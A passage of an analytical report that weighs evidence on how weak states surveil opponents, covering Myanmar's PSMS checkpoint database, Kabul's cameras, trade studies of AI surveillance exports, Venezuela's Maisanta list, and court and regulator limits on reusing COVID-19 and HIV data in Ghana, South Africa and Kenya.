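A government that already has the names of the people it wants has to find them, but it doesn't need to score a whole population. Myanmar's military, which seized power in February 2021, stops travellers and looks them up in a national database it calls the Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System (PSMS). Rights groups describe PSMS as an AI tool that recognises faces, but most people who have watched officers use it describe someone reading or typing the details on an identity card.

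Myanmar is a low-capacity state with a strong army. Its 2024 census counted about 32 million people and missed about 20 million. By July 2025 the military had lost control of 14 of the 17 townships in Rakhine State.

### At the checkpoint

In May 2025 a bus from Yangon stopped at a checkpoint near the city of Mawlamyine, where a policeman was entering details from passengers' identity cards on a tablet. One passenger, a former medical student, had joined the Civil Disobedience Movement, whose members stopped working or studying in protest at the coup. She told Frontier Myanmar for its report *Electronic oppression* (2025) that she was afraid the policeman would find out, but he let the bus go on with everyone aboard. The driver's assistant later told her that checking every passenger would take too long, so the policeman had picked young people from regions where the resistance is strong.

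A young man in Mawlamyine said soldiers had looked up his registration number on their phones, according to BNI's *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system*. In BNI's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents*, a civil servant who had joined the movement described trying to leave the country at Tachileik, on the Thai border. An officer scanned his card and entered his number, and the screen showed "Black List". The officer refused to let him cross but did not arrest him.

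Hotels and bus companies help screen people. SHAN's *Military Council Intensifies Security Measures in Taunggyi Ahead of 2026 Election* reports that in August 2025 the authorities in Taunggyi, the capital of Shan State, ordered PSMS screening of hotel guests and bus passengers and threatened legal action against operators who failed to comply. The Irrawaddy's *Myanmar Junta Launches Street Phone Checks as Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2025) describes the reported arrest of a woman in her twenties in Mandalay after the system flagged her hotel registration. Screening through hotels greatly helps a state with few officers, because hotel staff collect the details and the authorities know where each guest is staying.

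### Where the records came from

The immigration ministry began building the database in 2022 by digitising its paper identity records. By late 2023 the military said it had digitised 52 million identity records and more than 13 million household files. *Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism*, an analysis by Su Mon Thazin Aung for Fulcrum, a Singapore research institute's website, calls the 52 million records biometric. Frontier Myanmar's reporting suggests that most of them were old paper files. Officials have since scanned the fingerprints, faces and irises of people over ten, but the number is unclear and may be only a few million.

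Clerks copied the forms by hand. An immigration officer told Frontier Myanmar that the forms were full of errors and that staff "often had to guess what was written". At four minutes a form, the rate assumed earlier for the million-household register, typing 52 million records once would take one clerk about 1,900 years of work, or about 1,300 clerks a year and a half. If the military's figure is even roughly right, a weak administration found the staff to digitise a whole population's records when its rulers wanted it badly enough. Software that reads handwriting might have saved much of that labour, but the government managed without it.

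The system may draw on several other collections:

| Records | Official reason for collecting them | Evidence that PSMS uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Paper identity and household files | Citizenship and residence | Strong: officials check travellers against the digitised files |
| Fingerprints, faces and irises | New identity documents | Officials add them to the database, but accounts differ on whether officers search with them |
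| 2024 census | Population count and voter list | Human Rights Myanmar says the military used it to track dissidents, without explaining how |
| SIM card registration | Preventing fraud | Fulcrum reports cross-checks against phone users' profiles |
| Hotel guest lists | Security | Several reports of screening and arrests |

None of these is a collection of emergency data. The plan for a digital identity card also predates the coup. Nationality for All's *Myanmar* (2025) dates the first pilot to 2016 and the announcement of a biometric version to 2020. The campaign group Human Rights Myanmar warns that the military may secretly obtain welfare or health records, but presents this as a prediction. No account connects PSMS with the data on Rohingya refugees that Bangladesh sent to Myanmar.

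The system's closest link to an emergency is the earthquake that struck near Mandalay in March 2025. A protest leader told BNI that many resistance groups had entered the cities to help, and that low-ranking officers who would not know them by sight could now become suspicious after checking a card number. No one has reported that the earthquake added data to the system, but it brought wanted people to places where officers could check them.

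### Typed number or recognised face

In a submission to the UN human rights chief, Human Rights Myanmar wrote that PSMS combines AI with digital identity cards and face recognition, and can identify people from a picture of their face alone. Mizzima's *Myanmar junta deploys AI-powered Russian and Chinese tracking system* (2026) cites the Spring Revolution Database, a group that collects evidence of war crimes, as saying that the system combines face recognition and biometric data from the Chinese company Huawei with a Russian application. Frontier Myanmar heard claims that the technology was Chinese and claims that it was Russian, but could confirm neither. Its sources said officials were in practice checking personal details by hand against the digitised database.

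Human Rights Myanmar has become less definite in its own claims. The table of linked databases in its *Myanmar’s repressive use of AI to counter “terrorism”* (2025) has a column for "potential" AI functions, such as linking a face on a street camera to phone records. In *The effect of digital repression on transitional justice in Myanmar*, the group writes that the system reportedly uses advanced technology, "including perhaps facial recognition". It says that its knowledge comes from leaks, partners and whistleblowers, and that officials who talk risk prosecution under the Official Secrets Act. This explains the gaps in its evidence, but they still make its first account less reliable.

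Part of the disagreement may come from treating street cameras and the tablets used beside highways as one system. Yangon, Mandalay and the capital, Naypyidaw, have street cameras from the Chinese companies Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua with software that recognises faces and number plates. Fulcrum reports that the military has arrested protesters after matching faces from camera footage. A government can own both cameras and tablets without having connected them. A local security industry insider told Su Mon Thazin Aung that the system was not yet fully integrated and that the authorities still relied heavily on watchlists compiled by hand.

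The easiest way to decide between the two accounts would be to see what happens when a wanted person carries someone else's card. If the system looks up the card number, it returns the other person's record and the traveller passes. If it compares the traveller's face with all stored records, it should find them whichever card they carry. Such cases should arise, because the Danish Immigration Service (2025) found that people in Myanmar can buy false papers relatively easily. The reported arrests that include any detail about the method involve a card or a hotel registration. In one, according to Progressive Voice's *Digital Tyranny* (2025), soldiers in Kalaw stopped a 29-year-old woman after scanning her identity card.

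Mistakes would also help to tell a look-up from a face search. A look-up goes wrong when a clerk has mistyped a number or mixed up two people's files, while a face search goes wrong when two people look alike. Speed is another clue, because the policeman at Mawlamyine would have had less reason to check only some passengers if he could have pointed a camera at each one. But a code on the card would also have made the queue move faster, without any AI, and the identity documents issued since 2024 carry one.

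An officer may also enter the card number and then compare the stored photograph with the traveller, either by eye or with software. This would explain why people speak of matching images, but the system would still need the card to find the record.

The evidence for a look-up at ordinary checkpoints in 2025 is better because it comes from people who watched officers do it. The evidence for 2026 is less certain. BNI reported an upgrade in October 2025 to identify more suspects, and the software has reached version 1.2, according to the Spring Revolution Database. Tech Policy Press' *Five Years After Coup, Myanmar’s Digital Authoritarianism Enters New Phase* (2026) mentions reports of iris scans at roadside checkpoints, but calls the system's full impact "difficult to unpack and measure".

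If PSMS only looks up records, Myanmar shows that a weakly administered state can search for its opponents across much of the territory it controls using clerks, tablets and a network connection. That would be evidence against the claim that such states needed AI to do this. If officers do search by face, the case supports the claim for one of the six steps, identifying a person, in a country where false papers would otherwise be a good defence. The government could probably add face search without collecting much new data, because it has required a photograph from every phone user since 2022. Face search would reach the accuracy NIST measured only if the photographs were reasonably good and recent.

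### 1,657 arrests

Almost every account gives a figure of 1,657 people arrested between 7 March and 21 May 2025. Human Rights Myanmar attributes the figure to the military, describes those arrested as "fugitives" whose images matched the database, and treats the arrests as a result of the nationwide system. Progressive Voice also presents the figure as a national total. Frontier Myanmar, citing the local outlet Eleven Media, says police made the arrests in Mandalay Region alone. BNI also cites the region's police for a figure of about 1,650, but gives the period as March to April. The figure is more likely regional, since both outlets trace it to the same police force. The national total would then be higher and unknown.

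The figure works out at about 22 arrests a day. It includes political opponents, deserters from the army and police, and people accused of ordinary crimes, but nobody has published the proportions. It is also unclear how many of these people the police would have caught with the printed lists that officers used before. The military has an interest in making its system look effective, because fear of the system keeps people at home.

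In 2026, Mizzima and Fulcrum both reported that the authorities were targeting about 50,000 people, a figure that counts names, not arrests. *State repression increases under the Myanmar military's new leadership*, published in July 2026 by the conflict monitor ACLED, confirms that PSMS is in operation and finds that targeted arrests are concentrated in the urban centres of Yangon, Ayeyarwady and Mandalay, which the military controls tightly. It also reports that, according to the military's own data, the authorities detained more than 20,000 people for online content between 2024 and May 2026. That total comes from social media monitoring, so little can be inferred from it about checkpoints.

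Reports of individual cases also need checking. Mizzima dates the Kalaw arrest to 20 December, but SHAN and Progressive Voice had already reported it in the summer of 2025, dating it to 2 July. The July date must be right, and Mizzima probably copied it wrongly.

About one person in a thousand is on the list, which has 50,000 names among 52 million records. A model used to predict who belonged on it would produce mostly false alarms, as in the calculation for an imaginary country of 8 million. A look-up avoids this problem because the authorities have already decided whom they want. Its errors come from the authorities listing the wrong people and from clerks mistyping records.

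### Errors and bribes

The military says it needs the national database to fight crime and protect national security, and officials in Mon State said tighter checks were needed to secure the elections of December 2025 and January 2026. A government fighting a civil war has reason to look for armed opponents and deserters, but Myanmar's military calls nearly the whole opposition "terrorist", including peaceful groups, so the security aim does little to limit who goes on the list.

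Some people do not know they are in the database. Police reportedly arrested a university student in Shan State in May 2025 because an entry made three years earlier listed her as someone who financed terrorism. Other records seem to be incomplete. A teacher in Yangon who had joined the Civil Disobedience Movement paid a broker 70,000 kyats, about $16, to check his record, and was told that it did not mention the movement. The broker could have been wrong, but the teacher then passed through checkpoints without trouble. Nobody has published a count of how often officers detain the wrong person.

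Digitising the records has also caused new problems for people the police aren't looking for. An immigration office refused to replace one man's lost identity card because staff could not find a number in the database for his grandfather, who had died in 1956. Officials used to skip such details because old files were hard to find. Frontier Myanmar reports that the man paid a bribe of 250,000 kyats and got his card within a month.

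Officers at checkpoints also take money. A driver in Mon State told BNI that soldiers nearly arrested a teacher after searching her phone, but released her when she paid. In Taunggyi, hosts and guests caught without an entry on the guest list pay between $7 and $16. CNI News (2026) found officials demanding money from travellers whose cards were out of date. Bribes let some wanted people who can pay escape, but they also give officers a reason to stop people who have done nothing. A more accurate database would do more to prevent these escapes than to reduce stops of innocent people.

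### Kabul's cameras

The Taliban have put much of their effort into cameras. Early in 2025 they let BBC journalists into a police control room in Kabul and said they were using 90,000 cameras to watch the city of about six million people. A spokesman for the former government's security forces said the capital had about 850 before August 2021. The software the BBC saw could track people by face recognition and sorted faces by age range, sex, and whether the person had a beard or wore a mask.

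Sorting faces in this way uses machine learning but does not identify anyone. An officer enforcing the government's rules on appearance can use it to look for men without beards and then send a patrol to the street. To put a name to a face, the software would need named photographs. The electronic identity card records could supply them, but there is no public evidence that the Taliban have connected the cameras to these records or to any database they may have captured in 2021.

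The Taliban say the cameras are for fighting crime, and told the BBC that crime fell by 30% between 2023 and 2024. Nobody independent has been able to check that figure. Some residents said the authorities had made households pay for the cameras by threatening to cut off their water and electricity. So a government short of money can build a large network by charging the people it watches, much as Myanmar's government makes hotels do its data entry. Finding enough staff to watch 90,000 camera feeds is harder, and here software that picks out faces or number plates probably does replace people. Kabul is therefore better evidence than Myanmar's checkpoints that AI extends what a weak state can see, though most of the people it sees are unknown to it.

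### "Safe city" systems in Uganda and Pakistan

Vendors use the term "safe city" for a package of street cameras, number-plate readers and a control room. Uganda bought one from Huawei for $126 million, Reuters reported in 2019. President Yoweri Museveni's government presented it as a response to a series of murders. In November 2020 police arrested the opposition candidate Bobi Wine for allegedly breaking pandemic rules on the size of rallies, and more than 50 people died in the protests and crackdown that followed. Police then announced 836 arrests and said the cameras had helped them track down suspects.

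Like the one from Mandalay, the announcement does not separate the people whom software recognised from those whom officers spotted on ordinary footage or seized in the street. It is unclear whether police could search the footage against the national identity register. Uganda's pandemic rules gave the police grounds for the arrest that set off the protests, but the camera system does not seem to have received any pandemic data.

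Fulcrum also points to Pakistan, where Chinese-built systems of face-recognition cameras cover the major cities, and to Cambodia, which is trying to add similar platforms to its security services. Su Mon Thazin Aung concludes that digital authoritarianism depends less on strong institutions at home than on a foreign seller willing to supply the technology. This is persuasive for cameras, which a government can buy and have contractors install, but less so for identification. In Myanmar, the most valuable component at a checkpoint is a list of names and numbers that local officials compiled and no vendor could have sold them.

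### Asking a chatbot to design the tool

A weak state might also use a general chatbot instead of consultants to plan a surveillance system. AI companies can see some of these requests. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably operated from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with the code and sales material for a tool that monitored social media for reports of protests in Western countries. The tool itself seemed to run on another company's open-weight model.

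In October 2025 OpenAI reported further bans on accounts that seemed to have links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help drafting a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and give warning when Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk were travelling. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim minority whom China has subjected to mass detention and surveillance. The proposal combined two of the six steps, linking records and flagging people, but OpenAI's report does not show that anyone built the system.

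All these users appear to come from one of the world's strongest states, which has engineers who could do the work themselves. The users may have wanted only to save time on paperwork. The reports are therefore weak evidence about countries without such engineers, where a chatbot's help should matter more. The reports also cannot rule out such help there, because a company sees only the requests made to its own service.

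## Statistical studies: who buys AI surveillance and what it does to people

A few economists have measured which kinds of country tend to buy AI surveillance and whether people on a government list end up worse off. Reports on individual systems, such as Myanmar's database or Kabul's cameras, can't show either.

### Who buys face recognition

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected international sales of face recognition and related surveillance technology from 2008 to 2021. They started with the sources behind an index that Feldstein compiled in 2019 for the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute. They then searched company websites and news reports for more sales, and research assistants checked each one. They found 1,636 sales and analysed the 1,488 among the world's 100 largest economies. China made 238 of those and the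 United States 211.

They counted a country as a mature democracy if it scored at least 7 on the Polity scale, a standard rating of political systems, and grouped the rest as "autocracies and weak democracies". A weak democracy in this sense has flawed elections or few checks on its leaders, but it may still have a capable administration.

Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI than autocracies and weak democracies did, averaging 18.2 deals each against 8.5. The finding that autocracies are more likely to buy it holds only in comparison with other advanced goods, such as robotics. After allowing for distance and the size of both economies, autocracies and weak democracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import a given type of advanced product from a given country, but only about half a point less likely to import surveillance AI. The World Bank leaves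 out this comparison when it writes that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import such technology.

Compared with its sales of other technology, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 2 to 42 points. American sales showed no such pattern.

#### Buying after unrest

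Beraja and colleagues also tested whether governments buy this technology when they face protest. They compared each autocracy or weak democracy with itself in other years. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a Chinese surveillance deal in the same year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. This result is narrowly significant by the usual statistical standard if the model allows for each country's own trend, and falls just short otherwise. Deals did not rise in the years before or after unrest, and mature democracies showed no similar pattern. The estimates for American exports are too imprecise to show whether they follow a different pattern from Chinese exports.

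The estimate's weakest assumption is that nothing else in the same year caused both the unrest and the deal. An approaching election could cause both, because it brings people onto the streets and gives a government a reason to buy cameras. Annual data also cannot show which came first, and a contract for a city's camera network may take months to negotiate. The measure of unrest is also broad, because the software that produces it scans the world's news and counts threats, demands and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence.

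The effects of buying are less certain. Only one of 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 that bought little. With so few countries, a gap that large in that direction would arise by chance about one time in nine. Elections also got worse in countries that bought more during unrest. But when Beraja and colleagues counted only "smart city" deals, in which a government is clearly the buyer, the decline shrank by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They think rulers who want more control may buy cameras and undermine elections at the same time, and they do not argue that the technology caused the decline.

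### What African governments spend

The number of deals does not show how much they were worth. Beraja and colleagues found a contract value for only about 5% of deals, with a median of roughly $22 million. IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy on Citizens* (2026) summarises a March 2026 report on spending by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre. The report found that eleven African countries had spent at least $2 billion on face recognition and number-plate cameras, mostly from Chinese suppliers. Nigeria spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million.

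The real total must be higher, because the researchers found no figures for two of the 11 countries and only incomplete accounts for the other nine. The Institute of Development Studies had earlier estimated African spending at about $1 billion a year, but that estimate covered a wider range of surveillance tools, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether spending is rising. There seems to be no comparable total for Asia or Latin America.

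Spending doesn't simply follow state weakness. Mauritius, which has about 1.3 million people and one of Africa's more capable governments, spent about $350 per person, while Nigeria, with well over 200 million people, spent about $2. Crime doesn't explain the pattern well either. The researchers found such systems in Zambia and Senegal, which they say have no terrorist threat or serious crime problem. They found no compelling evidence anywhere that the cameras had reduced terrorism or serious crime, and told the South China Morning Post that governments frequently used the systems against political opponents. That would be repurposing if the stated aim was public safety, but the data comes from street cameras rather than from records collected in an emergency.

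### What a searchable list cost Venezuelans

The best measurement of harm to people on a list comes from Venezuela and involves no AI. Over 18 months from late 2002, more than 4.7 million Venezuelans signed at least one of three petitions for a vote on removing President Hugo Chávez. The third petition forced a vote, which Chávez won in August 2004.

By then a program called Maisanta held the records of all 12.4 million registered voters. *The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009) reports that an official could type in an identity card number and see the person's name, birth date and address, whether they had signed the third petition, and whether they took part in several of the government's social programmes. The program therefore combined the electoral roll with welfare records. After the vote, its use spread through the public sector.

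Hsieh and colleagues obtained the program and matched its voters to national household surveys from 1997 to 2006. The surveys had no names, so they matched people by neighbourhood, birth date and sex, inferring voters' sex from their first names. They matched about two-thirds of the adults surveyed.

The gap in pay between signers and non-signers was steady until 2004. In 2005 and 2006 signers' pay fell by about 5% relative to everyone else's, and their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. The later journal version (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2011) reports a fall in employment of 1.3 points. Signers lost public-sector jobs in particular, and more of them ended up in informal work, which usually pays less and is less secure.

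The lists of people who signed each of the three petitions had been on a legislator's website until the vote, but the Maisanta program marked only those who had signed the third. Those people lost about 9% of their pay, while people who had signed only the earlier petitions had no measurable loss. This suggests that a program in which any manager could look up an employee did far more damage than names on a website.

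The pay losses may have another explanation. People who signed the third petition did so at official stations, after Chávez warned that their names would be recorded. They may therefore have been more committed opponents, whom a boss could spot more easily without software. If that explained their losses, people who had signed several petitions should have lost more than those who signed only the third, but both groups lost about 8%. A stronger reason for caution is that the pay of third-petition signers had already fallen by about 3% in 2003 and 2004, mostly before the program had spread, so some of their later loss may have had another cause.

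The study assumes that signers' pay would otherwise have kept pace with everyone else's. Signers were better educated, earned about 9.5% more and were more likely to live in Caracas, so a slump in skilled work could have looked like punishment. Hsieh and colleagues checked this by looking at non-signers who had more schooling or worked in jobs and industries with many signers, and found no clear fall in their pay. They also surveyed 1,248 people in 2008, and about a tenth of those who had changed jobs, only about 17 people, blamed politics.

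Maisanta avoided the difficult steps in reusing data. Voters had given their own details at the signing stations, a shared identity number could link the records, and managers could punish people by not renewing their contracts, so no officer had to visit anyone. The later Carnet de la Patria used the same basic idea with a scanner added. But Venezuela in 2004 had oil revenue and a computerised electoral roll, and wasn't among the weakest states. The case shows that a government can punish millions of people without AI, but not that a state like Afghanistan could.

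Punishment on this scale can also weaken the state that carries it out. Hsieh and colleagues estimate that moving skilled people into worse jobs cost Venezuela about 3% of its national output. The estimate is rough because it assumes that employers lost as much as workers did.

### Phone tracking and Israel's voluntary app

Repurposing may also make people less willing to cooperate in the next emergency. The closest statistical evidence comes from Israel. In March 2020, the health ministry released a voluntary contact-tracing app, HaMagen, and the Shin Bet began tracing infections through phone records. Toch and Ayalon (2021), in *How Mass Surveillance Can Crowd Out Installations of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps*, surveyed 519 Israelis that May. About a third had the app, and another 45 had installed and then removed it.

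People who thought the Shin Bet's tracking was useful were less likely to have the app. For each step up the scale of perceived usefulness, the odds of having installed it were 45% lower, after allowing for age, education, privacy worries and trust in the authorities. For an average respondent, that would mean a fall in the probability of having installed it from about 35% to 23%. People who thought the tracking was useful were also more likely to have removed the app, though the estimate rests on only those 45 people.

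Critics of repurposing fear a different effect. The people who skipped the app were those who approved of the surveillance, perhaps because they saw no need for an app when the state was already tracing everyone. Distrust of the authorities had no clear separate effect. The survey took place a year before the Shin Bet sent its threatening texts to people near Al-Aqsa, so it can't show how people react when a security service misuses the tool.

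The study's weakest point is that all the respondents lived under the same tracking, so Toch and Ayalon compare people with different opinions at one moment rather than Israelis with and without surveillance. Causation could also run the other way, if people who had already decided against the app then convinced themselves that the tracking was enough.

Even so, the effect would have mattered for public health, because the mass tracking worked badly. Israel's state comptroller found that between 3.5% and 4.7% of the people the tracking sent into quarantine caught the virus, compared with 24% of those identified by human tracers. If the tracking led people to skip a better tool, it made the emergency response worse without anyone misusing the data.

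Another result, closer to the fear about repurposing, is that people with stronger privacy worries about the app were less likely to install it. Respondents also worried about the app roughly as much as about the Shin Bet's tracking, although the app was far less intrusive. If people can't tell a careful system from an intrusive one, a scandal about the intrusive one could put them off both. A better test of the effect of repurposing would compare how often people checked in at venues before and after they learned that police had read the records, as police did in Perth.

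### Weak states or autocracies?

None of these studies tests the claim that AI has made surveillance affordable for low-capacity states in particular. A test would have to separate the effect of state capacity from that of regime type, which is difficult because autocracies and weak democracies tend to be poorer. A weak autocracy might buy cameras because its ruler fears protest, because it has too few police, or because a foreign bank will pay.

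Beraja and colleagues come closest. They tested regime type and 167 other national characteristics, one at a time, to see which were associated with buying surveillance AI from China. Each figure below is the difference, in percentage points, between countries above the median for a characteristic and the rest, relative to China's sales of other advanced technology.

| Characteristic of the buyer | Difference in the chance of a Chinese surveillance AI deal |
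|---|---|
| High energy production | +29 |
| Large labour force | +24 |
| Autocracy or weak democracy | +22 |
| Many riots | +21 |
| High arms imports | +20 |
| High government revenue per person | −10 |
| High national income per person | −24 |

Low income is as closely linked to these purchases as regime type is. Government revenue per person is the listed characteristic closest to state capacity, and countries with less of it bought more. But it is a poor measure, because an oil exporter can collect a lot of money with few officials. Because the study tested each characteristic separately, the figures cannot show whether weak administration matters after accounting for regime type, or vice versa. The 100-economy limit also excludes many of the smallest and poorest states, the states the claim is about.

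Other explanations, such as budgets, have some support. The Carnegie index found that liberal democracies used AI surveillance more than closed dictatorships, and that military spending was more closely related to its use than regime type was, according to the press summary *Politics doesn't determine whether a government uses advanced AI surveillance*. Beraja and colleagues built on the same bibliography, so the disagreement comes mostly from what each study compared. The Carnegie index counted which countries use the technology, while Beraja and colleagues looked at which countries buy more of it than their other imports would suggest.

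Finance may also help explain who buys AI surveillance. Feldstein reported that Chinese companies often offer soft loans (cheap loans with easy terms), and that countries such as Kenya, Laos and Uganda might not otherwise get the technology. Beraja and colleagues found that countries receiving more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy it, but a loan for one camera network could easily be hidden in total aid figures. Hicks (2022), in *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries*, reviewed the literature and found no reports that the Chinese state pressed governments to buy. Most of the reports reviewed named the quality of a country's governance as the main influence on whether it used the technology for repression, but Hicks notes that they relied on earlier judgements that researchers still dispute.

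The evidence for demand is somewhat better, because purchases rose in the same year as unrest. Nobody has tested falling AI prices as an alternative to these explanations. The trade data include contract values for only one deal in 20, so they can't show how prices changed. The unrest estimate also excludes the effects of anything that changed for all countries in the same year, including any worldwide fall in the price of face recognition.

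Researchers could test the claim more directly by adding Hanson and Sigman's estimates of state capacity to the trade data. They could then compare how purchases changed as prices fell in weak and strong autocracies, and in weak and mature democracies. If the claim is right, purchases should have risen fastest in low-capacity states of every regime type. Even that test would measure only what governments bought, and none of these datasets records whether a system ever received a refugee register or a patient list.

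## Courts, statutes and regulators: which legal limits held

A lawsuit can force a government to tell a judge which records it asked for and why, information that camera sales figures don't provide. Judges in Ghana, Kenya and Brazil have ruled on government orders to collect sensitive personal data, and South Africa's privacy regulator pursued a ministry over its COVID-19 tracing database. Machine learning was not the central issue in any of these disputes. They test the premise that weak states lack courts and regulators able to stop governments from reusing data for new purposes, although none of the four countries is among the world's weakest states.

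Most of the disputes involve purpose limitation, a legal rule that whoever collects personal data may use it only for the purpose they stated at the time. Whether a limit held depends on the court's ruling, how much data had changed hands before it, and whether officials obeyed it.

### Ghana's order for phone and mobile-money records

On 23 March 2020 President Nana Akufo-Addo ordered phone companies to share customer records so that officials could trace infections. His order, the *Emergency Communications System Instrument, 2020*, covers the numbers of everyone who makes or receives a call, the identity codes of handsets, phone locations and files on customers roaming abroad. It also covers merchant codes, which identify traders who take mobile money payments. The order sets up national registers of SIM cards and handsets, and lets officials check the entries by connecting the registers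 to "other external databases".

Little in the order limits use of the data to fighting disease. The president relied on a power to demand user information "in aid of law enforcement or national security", and the companies had to supply data to state agencies in any emergency. The order has no expiry date, no rule on deletion and no overseer. Ghana Telecom, which traded as Vodafone, told the court that the order gave the president power to request such data for national security or law enforcement. On that reading, police could have used the records without breaking any rule in the order.

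A private company, Kelni GVG, ran the platform that received the data. On 27 March it emailed the networks asking for more data than the order mentioned, including mobile-money details that weren't coded to hide customers' identities. Francis Kwarteng Arthur, a lawyer with a number on two of the networks, sued on 6 April 2020, according to Class FM's *Lawyer challenges Akufo-Addo’s attempt to secure private information of mobile subscribers*.

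The High Court took more than 15 months to rule. On 22 July 2021 Justice Rebecca Sittie upheld most of the order as lawful and proportionate for contact tracing, but struck out the demands for mobile-money data and for records of roaming abroad. Business & Financial Times' *The case of Arthur V National Communication Authority, Attorney General & others* quotes her view that there was "no way that a merchant code" could help trace contacts. Citi Newsroom reported that she had told the telecoms regulator to stop collecting subscribers' personal information, but her ruling was much narrower.

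The ruling left location logs and domestic call records in the order. An analyst would want these records most, since Aiken and colleagues found that call and text data alone predicted wealth almost as well as everything a phone company holds. The ruling therefore protected records of payments and foreign travel but did little to limit what a model could infer about people.

#### Whether anyone deleted the data

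Sittie also ordered the government and Kelni GVG to delete the mobile-money details they held from paper and electronic records within 14 days of 30 July 2021, according to MyJoyOnline (2021). She appointed the telecoms regulator, the National Communications Authority (NCA), to supervise the deletion. The NCA was one of the bodies Arthur had sued, and she had just ordered it to pay him 20,000 cedis for violating his privacy. Citi Newsroom reports that the government also had to tell the court's registrar when it had finished.

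There is no public confirmation that the data was deleted. The NCA appealed only against the damages. Nearly 19 months after the first ruling, in *Francis Kwarteng Arthur v Ghana Telecom Co. Ltd* (2023), the Court of Appeal upheld the award and added 20,000 cedis in costs. It also cancelled Sittie's instruction to amend the order within 12 months, holding that judges may declare a law invalid but can't compel the executive to pass one, let alone set a deadline. The judgment doesn't discuss whether anyone had deleted the data.

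The Business & Financial Times commentary, written after the appeal, still urged Ghana's Data Protection Commission to supervise the deletion and publicly certify it, so its author evidently knew of no such certificate. He also criticised the commission for staying out of the case and leaving a private citizen to bring it at his own expense.

According to the commentary, MTN Ghana, the other network Arthur sued, refused to hand over the disputed data before any judge ruled. MTN told the court it had asked the NCA for ways to comply without endangering its customers' privacy. Sittie awarded damages against Ghana Telecom, Kelni GVG and the NCA but not against MTN, which is consistent with the commentary. If this account is right, MTN's refusal is the clearest limit that held in Ghana. For customers of the other networks, the ruling barred further transfers but came too late to stop the earlier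 ones.

### South Africa's six-week deadline

Ten days after Ghana's order, South Africa created a tracing database with far more detailed limits. Regulation 11H, which Acts Online reproduces, required testing staff and laboratories to send the health department the name, identity number, address, phone number and test result of everyone they tested. Hotels that stayed open during the lockdown had to send their guests' details. The department's director-general could also order phone companies to supply the locations of infected people and their contacts without notifying those people first.

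The regulation attached these conditions:

- Nobody could disclose the information except to fight COVID-19.
- The department had to destroy phone-location data after six weeks unless contact tracers needed it in the database.
- Every week the director-general had to give a retired judge the names of everyone whose location the department had obtained.
- Within six weeks of the end of the national state of disaster, the department had to notify those people, de-identify the database and destroy whatever it had not de-identified. Only researchers and teachers could use what remained.
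- The department then had to report to the judge, who could give binding directions, and the report had to go to Parliament.

The justice minister appointed Kate O'Regan, a former Constitutional Court judge, to the role.

The final deadline depended on the government, which kept extending the state of disaster until 5 April 2022, two years after the database began. In *Can we trust big brother?*, the legal scholar Donnelly calls the location powers "sweeping" and warns against relying on anonymisation as a safeguard. Her concern has grown more serious as AI agents have become better at naming people in de-identified records. She also notes that South Africa's general privacy law, the Protection of Personal Information Act, did not take full effect until July 2020, and that organisations had another year to comply. For the first 15 months, then, the special regulation and its judge were the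 main legal protection.

#### The regulator's unanswered letters

A separate body, the Information Regulator, enforces the privacy law. Fasken's *Data Privacy* (2022) reports that on 22 April 2022 the regulator publicly asked the health department to show that it was complying. The regulator wrote repeatedly from May and sent a formal notice in November. The department acknowledged the letters but did not supply the information. The regulator also wanted a report from an independent IT security firm, which O'Regan had recommended. On 20 February 2023 the regulator referred the department to its Enforcement Committee, which decides whether a body has broken the law and recommends what to do about it.

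The department said it had done nothing wrong. According to Medical Brief's *Health Department in trouble with regulator over Covid-19 data*, Nicholas Crisp, a senior official, said the department had destroyed the information and reported in full to O'Regan in May 2022. A spokesperson told Research Professional News that the department would clear up a "miscommunication". Pansy Tlakula, who chairs the regulator, replied that O'Regan was not part of her organisation and that the department had to report to it separately. The National Institute for Communicable Diseases, which had also handled test data, had answered the regulator's questions.

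Both sides could be right. The department may have deleted everything on time and satisfied the judge while ignoring another body that was entitled to ask. But its assurance to the judge is not the independent technical check she had recommended.

The regulator seems never to have published an outcome. According to its annual report for the year to March 2023 (Information Regulator, 2023), the committee received six matters and considered four. The health department is not among those four. The report does not name the other two, one of which was deferred and the other withdrawn. The department does not appear among the committee's cases in the following year's report (Information Regulator, 2024) or in the regulator's online list of enforcement notices for 2023 to 2026. The department may have produced the proof, or the regulator may have let the matter drop.

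In July 2023 the regulator fined the justice department 5 million rand for ignoring an order to renew its antivirus and other security software, according to Daily Maverick (2025). At the time the regulator was still operating as part of that department, an arrangement it said could compromise its independence.

Nobody has reported that South African police asked for the tracing database, so there is no known test of the ban on using it for other purposes. The duty to delete the data was tested, because the department could have kept it. The department says it didn't, and no outsider has published evidence either way.

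### Kenya's lists of children with HIV

On 23 February 2015 President Uhuru Kenyatta told Kenya's county commissioners, who represent the national government locally, to collect up-to-date data on every schoolchild living with HIV, as the High Court recorded in *KELIN & 3 others v Cabinet Secretary Ministry of Health* (2016). ESCR-Net, a human rights network, says the directive also covered the children's guardians and a count of expectant mothers. Kenya's HIV epidemic was decades old by then, so this was not emergency collection in the narrow sense, but the order was made with the same haste and few of the usual checks.

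The government wanted to get the children into treatment. Sister Mary Owens, whose organisation cares for children with HIV, supported that aim but withheld the data while she took legal advice. She told KELIN, a Kenyan legal group that works on HIV, that this had put her in breach of the directive. Her organisation, KELIN and two individuals went to court.

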